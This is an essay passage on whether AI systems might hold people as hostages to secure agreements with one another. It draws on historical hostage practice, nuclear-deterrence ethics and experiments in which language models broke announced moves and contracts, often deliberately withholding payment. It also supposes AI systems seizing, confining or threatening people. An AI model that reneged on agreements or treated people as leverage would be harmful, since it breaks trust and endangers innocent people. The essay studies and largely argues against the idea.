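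Reading real programs is harder. In a 2013 tournament, entrants' programs could inspect one another, but according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), this analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. AI models have since become fairly good at it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. It still misjudged about one strategy in eight, and these were short programs written by people. A large AI model's decisions come from billions of numerical settings that nobody can read as code. One system could submit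 a short program to act for it, but the other would still have to make sure that only this program controlled what happened.

If neither system can read the other, they might build something that both can read. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that two superintelligent systems could jointly supervise the construction of a third and hand over power to it in small steps, until it could carry out the deal itself. The footnote compares this method to a royal marriage, but adds that a child is a far less reliable delegate than one that both parents designed and understood in detail. The new system would resemble one of Vattel's guarantors, except that the parties could shape its motives. Each party would have to be sure that the other had not hidden something in the new system's design.

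### Do AI agents keep their promises?

Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents keep agreements. Most of the experiments use large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, and none uses people as collateral.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models the rules of six simple games and a public announcement of what every player would do. Each model then chose its real move in private, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. The models departed from it in 56.6 percent of scenarios. In games with only two options, they did so more than 70 percent of the time when they could gain by it. Most showed no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. One reason may be that the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not promised anything themselves.

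*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested something closer to a real contract. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol each played the customer or the supplier in 180 catering contracts that ran for eleven weeks. Their partners were programs, one of which kept to the contract for as long as the model did. Against this partner, the models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games. GPT-5.6-Sol was the worst customer, and typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, which is an example of the last-stage problem. The rate of breach did not fall when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

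The models were told to maximise their own return. Telling them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, though suppliers then earned considerably less than a program that kept its contracts. This is an easy remedy for an agent's owner, but it would not help a rival system that had to trust the owner's instructions without seeing them.

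An analysis of the models' reasoning found that about 94 percent of the customers' breaches were deliberate, but only 56 percent of the suppliers' were. Suppliers had to cope with spoiled ingredients and lost deliveries that their customers could not see. If a supplier had given hostages, a customer who punished every shortfall would often have punished an accident. When a partner refused to perform from the start, the models stopped performing too in at least 89.5 percent of the relevant games. But ending a bad contract saves money, whereas harming a hostage has a downside for the holder, so this is weak evidence of whether an AI holder would carry out a threat.

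Automatic enforcement made a large difference in two other experiments. Wyse and colleagues had pairs of identical models cross a small board of coloured squares, where each often needed the other to pay for its moves. Six models played on 80 boards. When the players could only promise to pay, they failed to make 32 percent of the promised payments, partly because some had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B. In another version, the players negotiated a contract, a program made the payments, and any player that could not cover what it owed scored zero. The pairs' combined reward rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

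On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games with no contract and 79 percent with the automatic contract. The figure fell to 46 percent when another model had to interpret the players' conversation to decide what they had agreed. The players seemed to rely too much on the loose agreement and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared several devices by having six models play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Results are scored from 0 percent, if everyone is selfish, to 100 percent, if everyone cooperates.

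| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| One game, no device | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with a view of each partner's record | 32% |
| The same, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 23% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| Contracts with automatic payments | 80% |

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. Contracts and mediators worked best, and both need something outside the agents that always carries out the agreement. Reputation did poorly, which suggests that AI agents may not stay honest just to protect their good name. In a simulation where users gradually switched to the better-scoring models, repeated games, mediators and contracts all reached at least 99 percent.

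These results are weak evidence about what a powerful system with its own goals would do, because the agents were playing for points under instructions from researchers. They do suggest that agents with no attachment to promises can still cooperate when a penalty is certain. But the penalties were lost points, which the agents' instructions had made valuable to them, and the experiments did not test whether an AI system would value human beings comparably.

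### The best case for human collateral, and the best case against

The arrangement makes most sense if the alternative is terrible. Suppose that without a deal the two systems would fight a war that the giver counts as a loss of 100. It values the hostages at 200 and counts their custody as a loss of 50 whether or not it keeps its promise. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, keeping the promise gives it 10 − 50 − 20 = −60, which is better than war, while cheating gives it 16 − 50 − 160 = −194. A system that cared deeply about people could then reasonably hand over a few of them to save many more, as kings gave up sons they loved.

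People might also be the only security available. A war could make money in escrow worthless. A system can rebuild computers or keep copies of data, but it cannot replace a particular person. A holder with no use for the hostages would also have little temptation to keep them.

The holder has to be sure the giver cares about the hostages. Any system can claim to care, and one that was indifferent to people would find it easiest to send them. A holder that could examine the giver well enough to confirm its concern could probably also find out whether it meant to keep its promise, and so would not need hostages. Otherwise the holder would be guessing, as Stephen was with William Marshal's father, but with much less evidence.

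Showing concern for people is also risky if the other system has none, because it reveals what to threaten. The other system could then demand concessions by threatening anyone within its reach, even without an agreement.

The weakest part of the case for human hostages is the idea that an AI system might have nothing else to offer. To deliver people into custody and keep governments from rescuing them, the system would need money, machines and helpers, and it could offer those as collateral instead.

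## What being held as collateral would mean for the people

Two AI systems might use people as collateral even if money or computers would serve better. Nobody has tried this, so any account of how the people would fare has to draw on the history of hostages and the philosophy of nuclear deterrence, where writers often describe civilians within range of an enemy's missiles as hostages.

### Would the old restraints hold?

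Bennett and Weikert write that medieval holders killed, starved and mutilated hostages, and that some hostages "disappeared". But executions were rare, and many hostages lived comfortably. Their rank helped protect them, and ruling families were often related. Holders also feared reprisals and disgrace, and some hoped that a hostage would go home and govern as a friend.

Rank protected hostages because the holder belonged to the same social order. In Herrmann and Palmieri's account, noble hostages generally lived much as they had at home. Some Greek states gave former hostages tax exemptions, according to *Roman Conduct toward Foreign Hostages*. An AI system would have no fellow nobles to offend by mistreating a hostage of high rank. High rank could even lead to worse treatment, since Herrmann and Palmieri observe that modern captors, who share no social code with their victims, often treat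 higher-ranking hostages more severely.

An AI system cannot marry into a family, so kinship would not protect the hostages either. Concern for people, learned in training, could protect them instead, even those with no famous relatives. But that concern also weakens the threat to harm them, so hostages would give the most security to the systems least likely to treat them kindly.

Fear of reprisal would carry over to AI systems more easily. Philip V of Macedon could have made trouble for Rome if it had abused his son, and an AI giver could likewise stop a payment or attack the holder's computers. If both systems gave hostages, each could threaten the other's people, but this would restrain a holder only if it cared about the people it had given. Fear of reprisal is weakest when the giver has just surrendered, as ancient givers usually had, and it disappears if someone switches the giver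 off.

Even a holder with no sense of honour would have reason to want a good reputation, because other systems would hesitate to give hostages to one that mistreated them. But reputation depends on what outsiders can see. Carthage's envoys were able to tell the Roman Senate that the hostages at Norba were uncomfortable. People in an AI system's custody would need a channel for complaints that the holder could neither block nor fake, and a video call would not be enough if the holder could fabricate one. Concern for reputation can also encourage cruelty after a breach, since a holder may want to be known for carrying out its threats.

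An AI system holding hostages could hope to gain a friendly future ruler only while people held power that was useful to AI systems. It might have reason to be kind to a young hostage who was likely to become a minister or run a chip company, but it would gain nothing by educating her if AI systems made the important decisions.

### What the holder has reason to do

Without those restraints, the holder's treatment of people would depend mostly on what the agreement rewarded, which would be keeping them alive, identifiable and in custody. The holder would need to feed them, treat their illnesses and protect them from outsiders, and they might well be physically safer than they had been at home.

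A system that held people only as security would have no reason to spend more than it took to keep them alive and recoverable. Company, daylight and something to do would matter only if their absence shortened lives or if the giver checked. The cheapest arrangement might be a small locked room, or even sedation. Many of the freedoms that Roman hostages enjoyed were also security risks, so such a system would have reason never to grant them. Visitors helped the Tarentines to escape, and hunting trips gave Demetrius of Syria cover for his escape. Walker notes that a holder could cancel such privileges without notice, and that hostages evidently had nobody to appeal to.

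The giver could write better conditions into the agreement and treat neglect as a breach, and it would have reason to if it cared how the people lived. A system that only wanted its engineers back would insist on less, perhaps just that they return fit to work.

The holder also has a reason to keep people for as long as the leverage is worth more than their upkeep. If robots guarded them cheaply, even slight leverage would be reason enough to hold them another year. This incentive would be strongest if the holder also judged whether the giver had met the terms, as the British did while they held Tipu's sons in Madras.

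### From seven people to a whole population

A holder with a small group of named hostages would probably watch them closely and take care to keep them alive. Suppose the giver would gain 6 by breaking its promise, counts the loss of each hostage as 1, and is sure to lose them all if it cheats. The holder then needs at least seven hostages for the promise to hold. If it has exactly seven, one death would leave too few, but a holder with a thousand could lose 993 and still have enough. It could also kill some after a minor breach and threaten the rest. The giver might object to the deaths or abandon the agreement, but only if it learned of them.

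Holding millions of people in custody is impractical, so the holder would more likely threaten them where they lived. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer describes Americans and Russians under nuclear deterrence as "hostages who lead normal lives." They were not confined or injured, and most rarely noticed the threat. He adds that people would not have accepted deterrence for long if it had required restraining millions. That limit depended on governments needing their citizens' consent, and an AI system with its own machines might not need anyone's consent.

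For the threat to work, people living normally under it must also remain easy to harm. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), points out that if an enemy disperses its civilians or builds a missile defence, a country relying on deterrence has to find a new way to endanger those civilians. By the same logic, an AI system whose security depended on threatening a city's electricity supply would have reason to stop residents from installing generators or otherwise protecting themselves, even though it might not lock them up.

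An agreement with no end date is worse for people in custody. Herrmann and Palmieri mention Jean d'Angoulême, a French count who was handed to the English under a treaty of 1412 and remained a hostage for thirty-three years. Isolation adds to the danger. According to *Hostages & Captive Taking in the High Middle Ages*, a conference report, nobody but their jailers had seen King Manfred of Sicily's sons for more than twenty years, and by 1284 many people assumed they were dead. The sons were captives who secured no promise, but a hostage whom nobody can visit is in much the same danger.

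A treaty between two kings had to allow for the kings' deaths, and Vattel thought that hostages for a personal agreement should then go free. AI systems need not age, so an agreement between two of them could outlast everyone held to secure it, and the holder would need replacements. It could take new people every few years, as Rome did with most of its Syrian hostages, which would spread the burden but bring more people into custody. Or it could keep the children born in custody, who would never have lived anywhere else.

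### Does being valuable keep people safe?

Some people might still be better off as collateral than if they had no value to an AI system. A system indifferent to human beings might let them die to use their land or electricity. If a second system would keep a burdensome promise to get them back, the first has a reason to feed and guard them. There is historical support for this. Herrmann and Palmieri say that captors usually took good care of prisoners they hoped to ransom, and at Acre the crusaders killed the prisoners who had no money.

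This protection depends on a bargain that the hostages do not control. Herrmann and Palmieri describe present-day captors who value a hostage only for what other people will pay, and who can dispose of a hostage like an object that is no longer useful. Hostages held by an AI system could lose their value if the system that gave them lost a war, was shut down or changed its goals. Even an agreement that ended well might leave them stranded, because a system that had needed its engineers in the first year might have replaced them with machines by the tenth and have no reason to ask for them back.

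Rome kept its Carthaginian hostages in honourable custody even after they had lost their value as collateral. When it destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, they no longer had a government or parents to go home to, and Walker calls them "politically meaningless". The Egyptian court killed Cleomenes's family in a similar position. Walker suggests that the Romans accepted some responsibility for their hostages, regardless of what the hostages were worth. This kind of restraint can protect people who are no longer useful as collateral, but an indifferent AI system would lack it.

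The argument from value is good only when people already face death and being held as collateral would delay it. It is a poor reason to set up the arrangement, because whatever makes people valuable to one system also gives another system a reason to seize them.

### A reason to demand people

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a scenario in which an AI system controls valuable resources and has learned what people care about by observing them. Other AI systems could try to extort those resources by threatening what people care about most, for example by threatening to kill someone. Bazargan (2014) uses a philosophical example with the same structure, in which a villain will kill fifty hostages unless you kill one innocent person she hates. The threat gives you a moral reason to do something terrible, but it would give no such reason to someone who did not care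 about the fifty.

An AI system that cared about the people held as collateral could not easily hide it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that observers learn what an agent values by watching what it does.

Baumann's remedy is to give the system an extra goal that matters to nobody else, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere. If the system refused to give in and the blackmailer carried out the threat, nobody would be hurt.

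Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build this into language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The harmless threat was to burn money, for instance $100 that the blackmailer would otherwise have spent on advertisements attacking the user's business. They wrote 101 scenarios and checked whether a model gave in to the harmless threat as often as to the real one. Instructing the model worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a three-step method. The model first decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and a fresh copy that doesn't know about the change decides whether to give in. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

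If this worked reliably, a system that cared about people could offer its own money as collateral, to be burned if it broke the agreement. It would mind that loss as much as harm to a person, so nobody would need to go into custody. The difficulty is convincing the other side that it would mind. The experiments tested how the models reacted to threats, not whether a blackmailer would believe in the new goal. A system's everyday behaviour also gives far more evidence that it cares about people than that it cares about platinum. Baumann also warns that a blackmailer might threaten the people and the sphere together.

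### Who agreed to it?

Volunteers, whom Smail wanted for his superpower exchange, are the easiest case to defend, since an adult who understands the danger can reasonably accept a great deal of it to prevent a war. But a hostage who can leave at any time doesn't secure an agreement. Volunteers therefore have to give up the right to leave, which people in medical trials usually keep, before they know what custody is like or how long it will last. Circumstances can also leave volunteers little choice. In 1347 the burghers of Calais offered themselves to Edward III of England to save their city from destruction. An AI system could create similar pressure by offering a large sum to a poor family.

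A parent or ruler who gives a hostage consents on the hostage's behalf. Parents decide many things for their children, but they are supposed to use that authority for the child's benefit, not to secure their own promises. A ruler has a better argument, since states also conscript soldiers, and a king who sent his son at least shared the loss. But Vattel thought that even a sovereign could pledge only a hostage's liberty. A government that let an AI system hand over citizens as hostages today would be responsible for giving them and would face the same limits.

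An AI system acting by itself has no authority over anyone. Two systems cannot gain authority over a third party by agreeing to it, just as two strangers cannot trade a neighbour's house. If a system sends people who have not volunteered, it is taking part in a kidnapping, even if the agreement carefully provides for their return. Caring about them would not excuse this, since a system that cared about people would be better able to recognise what it was doing to them.

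### Can it be right to threaten the innocent?

The best defence comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in an essay first published in 1978 and included in his *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. Kavka argues that some threats are exceptions to what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, the common assumption that if an act is wrong, intending to do it is wrong too. People who intend to retaliate in order to prevent an attack may not want to retaliate, and they never have to if the threat works. The intention does good through its effect on the enemy. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, if the disaster is terrible enough, the threat is likely to prevent it, and a bluff probably would not.

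Suppose a war between two AI systems would kill all one million people in a region, and taking a hundred of them hostage would cut the chance of war from 10 percent to 1 percent. Expected deaths would fall from 100,000 to 10,000. These figures are invented, but anyone who rejects the arrangement has to explain why a hundred people's freedom matters more than preventing 90,000 expected deaths.

Kavka's conditions are hard to meet, however. He expects few real cases to meet them, because a bluff will usually be enough. AI systems that could inspect each other's workings might be unable to bluff, but they would also have less need of hostages. And if some other collateral would prevent the war, threatening people is unnecessary and his defence of it fails.

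Nuclear deterrence also leaves its hostages free and unharmed while it works, whereas people in custody lose their freedom on the first day. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing reckless driving by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer thinks the comparison is unfair, because civilians threatened by missiles are not tied to anything. It would be fair for people whom an AI system had locked up.

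According to E-International Relations, the philosopher Steven Lee objects that holding innocent people as nuclear hostages makes them pawns for ends that are not their own. Dworkin gives a stronger version, asking whether someone making a threat could justify it to the people it endangers. The threat is easier to justify if those people have been warned, can avoid the harm, and would be at fault for whatever triggered it. Fining drunk drivers to pay for accident victims passes this test. A hostage may know the danger, but suffers if someone else decides to break the promise.

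Dworkin also allows the justification that the people at risk could expect to gain. He doubts that it works for enemy civilians, but it might work here. In the example, each hostage's own chance of dying also falls from 10 percent to at most about 1 percent, as long as the holder harms them only after a breach. But the neighbours who stay at home get the same protection without losing their freedom, so a hostage could accept the reasoning and still ask, "Why me?" Having volunteered would answer that, and a fair lottery might, but being someone an AI system happened to be able to deliver would not.

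The threat also requires a holder willing to carry it out. Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot sincerely intend to do what it knows would be wrong, so it would have to corrupt itself to make the threat. A machine could make the decision instead, but Walzer replies that the people who designed it or ordered its use would still be responsible for the killing. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, restates the dilemma that a deterrent needs some prospect of use, but making use easy could have highly immoral consequences. To make an AI system a convincing holder of hostages, a developer would have to make it willing to harm innocent people, and could not be sure that it would do so only after a broken promise.
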